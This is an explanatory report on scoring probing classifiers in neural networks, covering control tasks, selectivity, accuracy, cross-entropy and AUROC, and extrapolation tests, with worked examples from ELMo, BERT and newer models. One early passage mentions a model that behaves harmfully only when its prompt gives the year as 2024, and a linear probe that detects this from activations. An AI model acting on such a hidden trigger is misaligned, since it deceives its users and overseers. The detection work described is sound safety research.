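# Scoring Probing Experiments: Selectivity, Interpolation and Extrapolation

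## What a probing experiment measures

A neural network turns each input into long vectors of numbers on the way to its output. In a language model, a word's representation at a given layer is the vector of activations the model computes for it there. No designer decided what the individual numbers should stand for, and looking at them will not show whether the network separates nouns from verbs, or true statements from false ones. Researchers often use probing to find out. They pick a property, train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the representations, and take the probe's success as evidence that the representations carry the property.

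*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors, one for each word in the vocabulary). Its uses have since widened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that behaves normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when the year is 2024. It also describes a linear probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues that identifies the harmful cases from the activations alone. Whatever the property, the result is a number, and quite different things can produce the same number.

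### From frozen network to score

The researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, runs a labelled dataset through it, and stores each example's representation at the chosen layer together with its label. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these pairs. The score is how well the probe predicts the labels in the remaining pairs.

The network is kept frozen because training it on the probe's errors would make the property easier to predict from its representations, and the experiment would then measure the effect of that training. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, therefore prevent the probe's training signals from flowing back into the network.

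A probing experiment can be quite small. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) took 1,000 English sentences for training and another 1,000 for testing from a grammatically annotated collection. They ran the sentences through BERT, a language model that much of this literature examines, and trained a separate probe on each of 13 sets of representations, one from each of the network's 12 layers and one from the input vectors below them. They trained each probe for five passes over its training data.

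Two kinds of probe dominate. A linear probe multiplies the representation h by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and turns the result into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row for each possible label, so each label gets a weighted sum of the entries of h, and the softmax function converts these sums into positive numbers that add up to one. An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) inserts at least one hidden layer:

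p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

Here g is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero, and the formula leaves out the added constants. The hidden layer lets the probe combine features, so a small MLP probe can predict, for example, a label that depends on whether two features agree, which no weighted sum of the two can predict. This ability is useful because a network may well encode a property in a non-linear way, but it is also the main weakness of MLP probes, as explained below.

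### Two recurring tasks

Most of the work on the method itself uses two tasks from grammar. Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word its class: noun, verb, adjective and so on. Dependency labelling concerns the links between words. In a dependency analysis every word except one hangs from another word, its head, and the label names the grammatical relation between the two. The probe gets the representations of both words and has to predict the label. (In a close relative, dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find the head itself.)

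*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the example sentence "greed can blind love", whose full analysis follows.

| Word | Part of speech | Head | Dependency label |
|---|---|---|---|
| greed | noun | blind | nominal subject |
| can | auxiliary | blind | auxiliary |
| blind | verb | none | root |
| love | noun | blind | direct object |

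In "love is blind", by contrast, "love" is the subject and "blind" an adjective. A probe that is given only one word's vector can get such cases right only if the network has mixed information about the surrounding sentence into that vector. The tasks therefore suit the study of contextual representations, which differ from one occurrence of a word to the next. In linguistics, a word type is a distinct word of the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. The two sentences contain two tokens of the word type "love".

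Probes score high on both tasks. Kunz and Kuhlmann report that probes on contextual representations usually tag more than 95% of words correctly in their data, and that the best layers can exceed 90% on dependency labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an older language model, and got 97.2% tagging accuracy with a linear probe and 97.3% with an MLP.

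### Accuracy, cross-entropy and AUROC

These percentages are accuracies, meaning the share of held-out examples for which the probe gives the correct label the highest probability. Accuracy doesn't measure the probe's confidence. With two labels, a prediction counts the same whether the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

Cross-entropy takes the probabilities into account. For N examples with correct labels tᵢ and representations hᵢ, and with q for the probability that the probe assigns, it is

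H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(tᵢ | hᵢ)

and its unit is the bit. A correct label with probability 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits, one with probability 0.6 costs 0.74, and one with probability 0.1 costs 3.3. Lower is better. Probes normally train by minimising this quantity, even where the researcher goes on to report accuracy.

AUROC applies when there are two classes, positive and negative. It is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to random ranking, and 1 to perfect separation. AUROC suits detectors because researchers don't have to choose a threshold above which an example counts as positive. The probe for the year-triggered model reached an AUROC above 0.99. Accuracy, cross-entropy and AUROC can favor different probes, so researchers need to justify their choice of metric.

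### Three ways to a high score

When a tagging probe scores 97%, researchers hope it is because the network computes something like a part of speech and the probe reads it from the representation.

The probe may instead have memorised the labels that words had in training. Representations of words usually still contain the word's identity, which a probe can recover and use to recall its label. Pimentel and colleagues describe the pure form of this strategy, a "probe" with no trained parameters that returns a word's label from the training set if the word occurred there, and the most frequent label otherwise. This strategy works well for part-of-speech tagging because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. In the English data of the same study, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. A probe that received only the word's identity reduced this by more than four fifths,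 to 0.64 bits, and a probe on BERT's representations reduced it to 0.23 bits.

The probe may instead use a surface cue, an easily available feature that correlates with the label. Barez and colleagues mention word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Hewitt and Liang found a likely case when they compared the errors of ten MLP and ten linear probes. The MLP probes often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, while the linear probes did so much less. They hypothesise that the MLP probes picked up separate markers of plurality and proper nouns and combined them. Cues can also come from how a dataset was created. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) concerns probes that predict a language learner's proficiency level from an essay. Examiners often set the topic for each level,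 so a probe could do well by recognising the topic.

A toy corpus shows why the score cannot distinguish these. Suppose the training data is three sentences: "dogs run", "cats sleep" and "birds sing". Each word's representation has three parts: one marks its part of speech, one identifies the word, and one records whether it ends in -s. All the nouns in the training data end in -s and none of the verbs do, so each part is enough to predict every label. Now suppose three probes, each relying on a different part, are tested on new sentences. The memorising probe, which relies on word identity, answers "noun" for any word outside the training data.

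| What the probe relies on | "dogs sleep", "cats sing", "birds run" | "wolves hunt" | "geese hiss" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Word identity | 6 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Final -s | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

All three probes have an accuracy of 100% on the first set, even though the researcher held those sentences out of training, because the words are familiar and the suffix still goes with the label. Only "wolves hunt", which has unfamiliar words, exposes the memorising probe, and only "geese hiss", where the suffix goes with the wrong label, exposes the probe that relies on -s. In real probes, training can blend all three sources. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper, calls this the "probe confounder problem", in which the probe detects several signals, some of them unrelated to the property,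 and uses its training labels to combine them.

### Thermometer or craftsperson

Even with carefully chosen test sentences, a probe's success does not by itself show that the model has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation loses none of the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training examples can learn any task from it. The blog post gives the example of training a neural network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures. Nobody would conclude that the camera had learned to recognise objects, because the pictures only preserve the information that the network learns to use.

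Pimentel and colleagues turn this into a short proof. Write S for a sentence, T for the property, R for the sequence of representations that the network computes from S, and I(T; S) for the mutual information between T and S, that is, the number of bits by which knowing S reduces the uncertainty about T. A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, states that processing can lose information and never add any. Since the network computes R from S,

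I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

Now assume that the network never produces the same vector for two different words in context. The assumption is mild, given how many vectors there are. Some function then leads back from R to S, and the same inequality applies in the other direction:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

The representations therefore hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain text does. The same would be true of any network that meets the assumption, including one with random weights, so a perfect probe would provide information only about language, not about the network.

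A network can change how easily a probe extracts information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion on the savannah with the same image file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a viewer would recognize the danger only from the photograph. They also measured this effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Information about the correct class cannot increase from layer to layer, yet the error of a linear probe fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. Deeper layers arrange the remaining information so that a linear function can use it. Some of this benefit can occur without training. In a small network for handwritten digits, untrained random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

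Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places in a network at once. Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on the material. The thermometer comparison suits the modest claim that a layer's classes are linearly separable. A linear probe measures just that, and its training problem is convex, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution. But Alain and Bengio warn that with too many features a probe may simply overfit, which would make its results meaningless. The craftsperson comparison is better suited to the stronger claim that a network has come to represent parts of speech. In the ELMo experiment, the gap between 97.2% and 97.3% may come from non-linear structure in the representation or merely from a more capable probe.

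Belinkov writes probing performance as a function of the probe, the network, the network's training data and the probe's training data. A score of 87.8, his example, can't be judged high or low without a comparison. The usual baselines are a rule that always picks the most common label and the same probe on a network with random weights. Researchers use human performance or a model built specially for the task as an upper reference point.

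### Two meanings of "scoring function"

In most of machine learning, a scoring function measures how well a model does. Kunz and Kuhlmann use the term for a function that assigns each example a number for how hard it is, such as the length of the sentence that a word comes from. This report calls that number a hardness score, and uses "evaluation score" for any number that measures how well a probe does, such as accuracy. Researchers can use hardness scores to rank the examples and divide them into easy and hard sets.

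Researchers use hardness scores to build extrapolation tests. These tests use examples that researchers deliberately choose from outside the training range, usually harder ones, and measure whether the rule the probe has learned still works where the training data offer no close parallels. An interpolation test takes its examples from the same distribution as the training examples, usually by randomly splitting one dataset, and measures how well the probe handles new cases similar to those it was trained on. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that success on an extrapolation test is stronger evidence that a probe draws on linguistic knowledge in the representations.

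### The order of work

A probing study should first state its claim, because "the property can be decoded from this layer", "a linear function can decode it" and "the network uses it" need different evidence. Barez and colleagues stress that probing alone cannot support the last claim, since later layers may not use the information a probe finds. The study should then choose an evaluation score that suits the claim and run controls. One of these is the control task, which keeps the inputs but replaces the real labels with random ones that a probe can only memorise. The next step is to test directly for memorisation, using words or groups of examples that were absent from training, and then to test the probe outside the training range.

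The last step is to interpret the pattern of results. In the toy corpus, a probe that fails on "wolves hunt" has a different fault from one that fails only on "geese hiss", but a researcher who looked only at the first column of the table would report the same perfect score for both.

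## Building a control task and computing selectivity

Testing a probe on unfamiliar words, as with "wolves hunt" in the toy corpus, is one way to find out whether it has memorised its labels. Another is to measure how well the same kind of probe does when it can only memorise. Hewitt and Liang designed the control task for this purpose. Its labels are random, so the network cannot have learned them during its own training, and a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them.

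### Drawing the labels

For part-of-speech tagging, the researcher proceeds as follows.

1. List all the word types in the corpus, and count how often each part-of-speech tag occurs among the tokens.
2. For each word type, draw one tag at random, giving each tag a probability equal to its share of the tokens.
3. Assign this tag to every token of the word type, whatever the context, in the training and test data alike.
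4. Train a new probe of the same design on the new labels, and subtract its test accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels.

The result is the selectivity of the probe, in percentage points:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If C(v) is the label drawn for word type v, the control label of the i-th word xᵢ in a sentence is C(xᵢ), which does not depend on the rest of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang illustrate this with the sentences "The cat ran quickly." and "The dog ran after!", using the numbers 1 to 45 for the 45 tags in their data.

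| Word type | Real tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| The (in both sentences) | determiner | 10 |
| ran (in both sentences) | past-tense verb | 10 |
| cat | noun | 37 |
| dog | noun | 15 |
| quickly | adverb | 15 |
| after | preposition | 42 |

"Cat" and "dog" have the same real tag but different control labels, while "dog" and "quickly" have the same control label by chance. Knowing that "dog" is a noun therefore doesn't help the probe predict its control label, 15, which the probe can only memorise. A word with several parts of speech, such as "blind" in the earlier examples, still gets only one control label.

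Hewitt and Liang note that the exact distribution of the random labels isn't crucial, but they use the real one so that each label is about as common in the control task as in the real task. The labels do need to be random by word type rather than by token. If every token had its own random label, memorizing the training labels would not help on new tokens, and any probe would score near chance. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), which probes forecasting models, uses this simpler per-token control with four classes. In one of the models, control accuracy stays between 25.30% and 25.33% across the layers, and the paper notes that such a control does not measure the probe's capacity.

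The toy corpus is small enough to work through by hand. Half of its training tokens are nouns and half are verbs, so a coin flip can decide each control label. Suppose the flips give "noun" to "cats" and "sing", and "verb" to "dogs", "birds", "run" and "sleep". Suppose also that each of the three probes can read only one part of the representation. The word-identity probe learns all six labels. The part-of-speech probe must give one answer for all the real nouns and one for all the real verbs. Two of the three words in each group have the control label "verb", so it does best by always answering "verb", which is correct for four of the six words. The same holds for the probe that reads only the final -s. On the test sentences "dogs sleep", "cats sing" and "birds run", the scores are:

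| What the probe can read | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 67% | 33 |
| Word identity | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Final -s | 100% | 67% | 33 |

Selectivity detects the memorising probe, which accuracy on these sentences did not, but it misses the probe that relies on the suffix. Many words share a suffix, so a probe can't use it to memorise each word's label.

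Real probes receive the whole vector, including any information it contains about word identity. Their control accuracy shows how much they can memorise when memorising is the only way to predict the labels, but they may memorise less on the real task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* therefore defines selectivity for a probe family (all the functions that one probe design can compute) on a given representation.

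### The variant for dependency edges

In dependency edge prediction, the label is the position of a word's head in the sentence. Random positions would not work as control labels, because a word type that drew position 14 would have no valid answer in a ten-word sentence. Hewitt and Liang instead draw one of three behaviours for each word type, all equally likely:

- attach to self: the i-th word has position i as its head
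- attach to first: the head is position 1
- attach to last: the head is position T, where T is the length of the sentence, including punctuation

Their example is the sentence "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday." Some of its words and their heads are:

| Word | Real head | Head in the control task |
|---|---|---|
| Ways | Committee | Ways (self) |
| and | Ways | The (first) |
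| Committee | hold | Committee (self) |
| will | hold | final full stop (last) |
| a | hearing | The (first) |
| hearing | hold | final full stop (last) |
| on | hearing | on (self) |

"The" and "the" count as two word types because of the capital letter, and they have separate draws. Here, "The" at the start of the sentence attaches to position 1, while "the" before "bill" attaches to the final full stop. The control edges do not form a tree, but this doesn't affect the scoring, which checks each word's head separately and leaves out the root of the real tree.

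The probes for this task compare pairs of words. For the word at position i, the probe gives every position j a number for how well it would serve as the head, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The simplest version is the bilinear probe, the counterpart of the linear probe for pairs:

score(j, i) = hⱼᵀ A hᵢ

with a constant added and A a matrix that the probe learns. An MLP probe joins the two vectors and passes them through one or more hidden layers. To do well on the control task, either kind must identify the word at position i, recall its behaviour, and recognise which candidate is the word itself, the first word or the last.

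### The ceiling on control accuracy

Even a probe with a perfect memory cannot reach 100% on the control task if the test data contains new words. Training provides no information about the random labels of those words, so the probe has to guess. If s is the share of test tokens whose word types occur in the training data, and c is the accuracy of guessing, then

ceiling = s + (1 − s) × c

With "wolves hunt" added to the toy corpus's three test sentences, the test set has eight tokens, six of them familiar. A guess between two equally likely labels is right half the time, so the ceiling is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, or 87.5%.

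In a large corpus the ceiling is much higher. *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces* (2015) reports that about 2–3% of words are unseen in the standard development and test sets of the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a grammatically annotated corpus. It counts word types, whereas the formula needs tokens, so the figure is only illustrative. Suppose 3% of 10,000 test tokens are unfamiliar and guessing gets 15% of those right. A probe with perfect memory then gets 9,700 + 45 answers right, a ceiling of 97.45%. If it scored 97.3% on the real task, its selectivity would be about zero.

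Selectivity depends on the split because the ceiling does. A test set with more unfamiliar words lowers control accuracy, which can raise selectivity even if the probe's capacity is unchanged. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) provides an extreme case. It probes the Pythia language models at 19 points in their training. Some of its linear probes predict numbers, such as how common a token is, and for these tasks no token or token sequence in the test set occurs in the training set. The evaluation score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always giving the mean. Memorization cannot help the control probes on this test set, and their R² is negative throughout. Subtracting a negative score makes selectivity higher than the score on the real task, and for some tasks it exceeds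 1.

### The ELMo experiments

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang tested the method on ELMo, which has two layers that each read the sentence in both directions. ELMo is long out of date, but later studies have adopted Hewitt and Liang's experimental design, often unchanged. The two trained their probes on the 39,832 training sentences of the Penn Treebank and measured accuracy on its development set. By default, the MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The following results are for representations from ELMo's first layer.

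| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

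(Because of rounding, some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two accuracies.)

In tagging, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that the small gain may come from the more capable probe. The linear probe's accuracy isn't a pure measure of the representation either, since the probe predicts 71.2% of the random labels correctly.

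Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of the linear and MLP probes and found that the largest share of the MLP's improvement came from distinguishing adjectives from nouns before another noun. For example, the MLP probes correctly labelled "rental" in "rental equipment" as an adjective, following the corpus, while the linear probes labelled it as a noun. But a score cannot show whether ELMo's vectors encode this distinction or the MLP constructs it from other features in them.

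The dependency results are less clear. The MLP probes gain 3.3 and 4.9 points over the bilinear probe on the real task, but all three probes have low selectivity. The MLP with one hidden layer even learns the random attachments slightly better than the real ones, giving a selectivity of −0.7. This can happen because the real task isn't necessarily easier. In the control task, the word type determines one of three behaviours, whereas the real head depends on the sentence: "hearing" has "hold" as its head in the example and some other word elsewhere. The probe can memorise one behaviour per word type about as well as it can find heads, so its 92.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the representation, though the negative selectivity doesn't show that ELMo lacks syntactic information.

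The dependency figures in the paper's table are more reliable to cite than those in its running text. The text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7 and the two-layer MLP 1.3. In the table, these values belong to probes trained with dropout, a technique described below, and the default values are 6.6 and 1.9. The default bilinear probe's accuracies support the table, since 89.0 − 82.4 is 6.6. The paper's later comparison of layers also supports it, reporting a selectivity of 6.7 for a default bilinear probe on the same representations. With the corrected figure, the bilinear probe is still more selective than the MLPs, but by a much smaller margin.

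### Which constraints raise selectivity

The obvious remedy for a probe that memorises too easily is to restrict it. Hewitt and Liang tried several restrictions, looking for settings that lowered accuracy on the control task while barely reducing it on the real task.

The most effective constraint for tagging was to shrink the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10. The probe then has to predict each label from ten numbers, which are enough to distinguish 45 parts of speech but leave little capacity to memorize an arbitrary label for each word in a large vocabulary. For linear and bilinear probes, the equivalent is to limit the rank of the weight matrix. A linear probe of rank 10 reduces the representation to ten weighted sums and computes all 45 label scores from them.

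A second approach was to train on only 4,000 or 400 sentences, roughly 10% and 1% of the data. Earlier experiments by Zhang and Bowman informed the idea that a probe can learn a general rule from a few examples but has to memorise random labels word by word. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity in tagging. Part of the increase arose because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, so more test tokens are unfamiliar and the ceiling on control task accuracy is lower. In dependency edge prediction, smaller training sets were a poor choice because they also considerably reduced accuracy on the real task.

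Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also produced accurate and selective probes, especially for dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang tried strengths from 0.01 to 10 and found no obvious way to tell in advance which would work. None of the successful methods worked over a broad range of settings.

From these trials they picked one setting for each probe by hand, with the following results.

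| Task | Probe and constraint | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Default selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear, weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
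| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer, weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers of 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

(The settings are those in the caption of the paper's table. The running text differs for some of them, and gives 45 units for the tagging MLPs.)

For tagging, the smaller MLPs lose only 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task but more than 11 on the control task. Hewitt and Liang infer that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were standard at the time, were far larger than the task required.

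Dropout was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It sets a random share of the values entering or leaving a layer to zero at each training step, so that the probe cannot depend on any one of them. With a share of 0.4, it raised the selectivity of the linear tagging probe from 26.0 to 29.8. It lowered the selectivity of the two tagging MLPs from 4.5 to 4.1 and from 4.2 to 3.4, and their control accuracy rose. On dependency edges, it raised selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 for the bilinear probe and from −0.7 to 0.7 for the one-layer MLP, but lowered it from 1.9 to 1.3 for the two-layer MLP. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, had little effect on tagging but improved the dependency MLPs.

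These mixed results make sense because researchers normally use dropout to reduce the gap between training and test accuracy, and Hewitt and Liang point out that this is not enough to make a probe selective. In a control task, every token of "dog" has the same label in the test set as in training, so a probe that has memorised each word's label can have a small gap without being selective.

In Hewitt and Liang's table, their chosen settings give considerably higher selectivity than dropout for five of the six probes, not in all cases as they write. The exception is the bilinear probe, which has a selectivity of 7.9 with weight decay and 16.7 with dropout, though dropout lowers its accuracy on the real task by 0.6 points. Dropout is thus unreliable for MLPs, but a researcher with a linear or bilinear probe has good reason to try it.

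They generally recommend linear and bilinear probes, which were the most selective and didn't need a search for the right constraint. They allow an exception for properties that a network may encode non-linearly. On dependency edges, the constrained two-layer MLP still beats the constrained bilinear probe by 1.8 points, which they take as a sign that a bilinear function cannot extract some syntactic information. The constrained one-layer MLP no longer has any advantage, so the argument depends on the two-layer probe, whose selectivity is only 3.0.

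### Comparing layers

Selectivity can also change conclusions about the network. Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with a control task and added the usual random-weights baseline. Their baseline was an untrained encoder of the same kind as ELMo's two layers, run on ELMo's context-free word vectors.

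| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Layer 2 has the highest selectivity with both probes, and the untrained encoder has the lowest. The accuracy ranking is different. With a linear probe, layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2, which is barely more accurate than the untrained encoder. With an MLP probe, layer 2 is 0.1 points less accurate than the untrained encoder. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that layer 2 has learned nothing about parts of speech.

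The reversal comes from the control accuracies, which can be found by subtracting selectivity from accuracy on the real task. For the linear probe, they are 75.7% on the untrained encoder, 71.2% on layer 1 and 65.2% on layer 2. Between the two ELMo layers, accuracy changes by 0.6 points on the real task and 6.0 on the control task, so layer 2's lead in selectivity is due entirely to the control. The experiment's most direct finding is that word identity is harder to read from layer 2 than from layer 1.

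Hewitt and Liang use this to offer another explanation for the accuracy figures. Layer 1 is closer to the input, so its probes may score higher because they can use word identity more easily, not because the layer represents parts of speech better. A probe on layer 2 matches the accuracy of a probe on the untrained encoder while relying less on word identity, so some of its accuracy must come from properties that the trained layer has added.

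This reading is plausible, but the numbers do not establish it. A linear probe on layer 2 can still memorise well enough to predict 65.2% of random labels, and nobody has measured how much of that ability it uses on real tags. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* calls the result consistent with the word-identity explanation and adds that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer is better.

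Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2's higher selectivity as consistent across all probes, but the dependency results only partly support this. With the MLP, selectivity is −1.0 on layer 1 and 1.4 on layer 2, but with the bilinear probe it is 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Layer 1 is also 5.2 points more accurate with the bilinear probe, so on this task there is no reversal for selectivity to explain. Even without a control task, the untrained encoder is far less accurate than layer 1 (79.9% against 89.7%), and its selectivity is negative with both probes (−4.3 and −9.0).

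### The same measure on newer models

Linear probes have also been more selective than MLPs on later models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using a control task that gave each word form a random label. It compared a linear probe with an MLP of 64 hidden units at predicting a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind the form ("walk" for "walked"). Linear probes were more selective on average in both tasks, although for inflection the difference varied widely and was sometimes close to zero.

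Selectivity for inflection was between 40 and 60 points across models and languages, but for lexemes it was close to zero, even in early layers where linear probes identified 80–100% of English lexemes correctly. Li and Subramani attribute most of that accuracy to surface correlations. A simpler explanation is that a word's form nearly determines its lexeme, so the real task, like the control task, mostly requires recalling one label per word.

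Wang and colleagues also found negative selectivity when they probed Pythia for the distance between a word and its head and for the word's depth in the dependency tree. Selectivity was negative for both properties at all 19 points in training, in both model sizes they studied. They explain that a linear probe can easily read word identity from Pythia's representations, while distance and depth depend more on the sentence around the word. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so it can be used to track how a property develops even when every value is negative.

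In the same experiments, control scores barely changed during training. For many of the tasks, the selectivity curve therefore has nearly the same shape as the accuracy curve, and subtracting the control score barely changes when the property seems to emerge. With ELMo, control accuracy differed between layers by ten times as much as real accuracy, and subtracting it reversed the layers' ranking. Readers can tell these cases apart only if a study reports both accuracies along with the difference.

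## Fitting the control to the task, and where selectivity misleads

Hewitt and Liang assigned random labels to word types because they suspected that probes memorise the label of each word. Other tasks allow other shortcuts, and a control is useful only if a probe can learn it through the shortcut the researcher suspects. The units that receive random labels must therefore occur in both the training and the test data. If each example gets its own random label and no training example recurs in the test data, the control probe performs at chance, as it did with random labels for each token. Selectivity then equals accuracy minus chance, which a researcher can compute without training a control probe.

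### A sentence-level example

Sentence-level tasks easily run into this problem, because test sets rarely repeat a training sentence. Suppose a researcher probes for truth with statements such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru", half of them true. The statements name 40 countries. 80% of the statements about 20 of these countries are true, and 80% of those about the other 20 are false, so a probe could recognise the country and give its more common label. It could also use the wording, since 70% of the true statements use "is in" and 70% of the false ones use "lies in".

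To build a control, the researcher could flip a coin for each statement, or flip one for each country and give the result to every statement that names it. Suppose, as in the toy corpus, that each probe can read only one thing, and that the coin flips split evenly within both groups of countries. The results are then:

| What the probe can read | Real task | Control, one label per statement | Selectivity | Control, one label per country | Selectivity |
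|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 50% | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| Country | 80% | 50% | 30 | 100% | −20 |
| Wording | 70% | 50% | 20 | 50% | 20 |

With one random label per statement, the country probe gets a respectable selectivity of 30, but this is only its margin over chance. Using one random label per country instead reveals that the probe relies on the country. Neither control detects the wording probe, so the researcher needs a third control for wording. Random labels work badly there, because with only two wordings, both get the same label half the time. The researcher can instead shuffle the real labels among statements that share a wording. After the shuffle, 70% of the statements with "is in" are still labeled "true", so the wording probe scores 70% on both tasks and has a selectivity of zero.

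Wang and colleagues faced this choice with a probe that reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the coming verb is singular or plural. No beginning occurs in both their training and their test data, so a random label for each beginning would have left the control at chance. They tied the control label to the last token before the verb instead. That token is a strong clue to the real answer. Predicting the verb number that most often follows it in the training data is right 84.7% of the time, while always predicting "plural" is right 66.9% of the time. This may be because every sentence they selected has at least one noun between subject and verb that differs from the subject in number, as in "the keys to the cabinet", so a singular noun just before the verb suggests a plural verb.

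### Positions in a chain of reasoning

In longer texts, a probe can exploit the position of a token. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They copied the representation of each token in the chain into a second run of the same model, which had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the representation "recovering" if the second run answered correctly and "failed" otherwise, then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the representation alone.

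They split the data by question, so a probe was never tested on chains it had seen in training. Assigning a random label to each representation or question would therefore have been useless as a control, because the probe could not have learned the labels in the test set. Token positions do recur across the split, since every chain has a tenth and a fiftieth token. Position is also a plausible shortcut. Representations from early in the chain recover the answer more often, so a probe could estimate a token's position and predict the usual outcome there.

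Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. One draws a random label for each position and assigns it to every representation there. The other shuffles the real labels among the representations at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but assigns the successes to random questions. The table gives AUROC averaged over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Selectivity | Labels shuffled within positions | Selectivity |
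|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

Random labels test how precisely a probe can recover position, since the label of token 57 doesn't help predict the label of token 58. A probe that could identify every position exactly would reach an AUROC of 1. These probes reach about 0.6, so they can recover positions only roughly. Shuffled labels have a more practical use, which is to measure how much of the real score could be explained by position. With shuffled labels, even a probe that identified every position exactly would score below 1, because representations at the same position have different labels. A control AUROC of about 0.55 suggests that position explains little of the average result.

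Some individual results are weaker than the averages. On multistep arithmetic, the LLaMA probe has an AUROC of 0.879 and a selectivity of 0.180, so the shuffled control scores 0.699. Position could therefore account for about half of that probe's margin over 0.5. Mehrafarin and Konstas report that selectivity against the shuffled labels is positive for all 50 probes. For Qwen on causal judgement questions, however, the probe scores only 0.524 with a selectivity of 0.042, which puts the control at 0.482. Part of that selectivity comes from the control falling below chance. Against random labels, the same probe has a selectivity of −0.021.

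Neither control accounts for word identity. If numbers recovered the answer more often than connecting words at every position in the chain, a probe could succeed by recognising numbers. Shuffling labels within positions would break the link between numbers and labels, so the probe's advantage over the control would count as selectivity even though it came from recognising numbers. Detecting this would require a further control that shuffles labels among tokens of the same word type.

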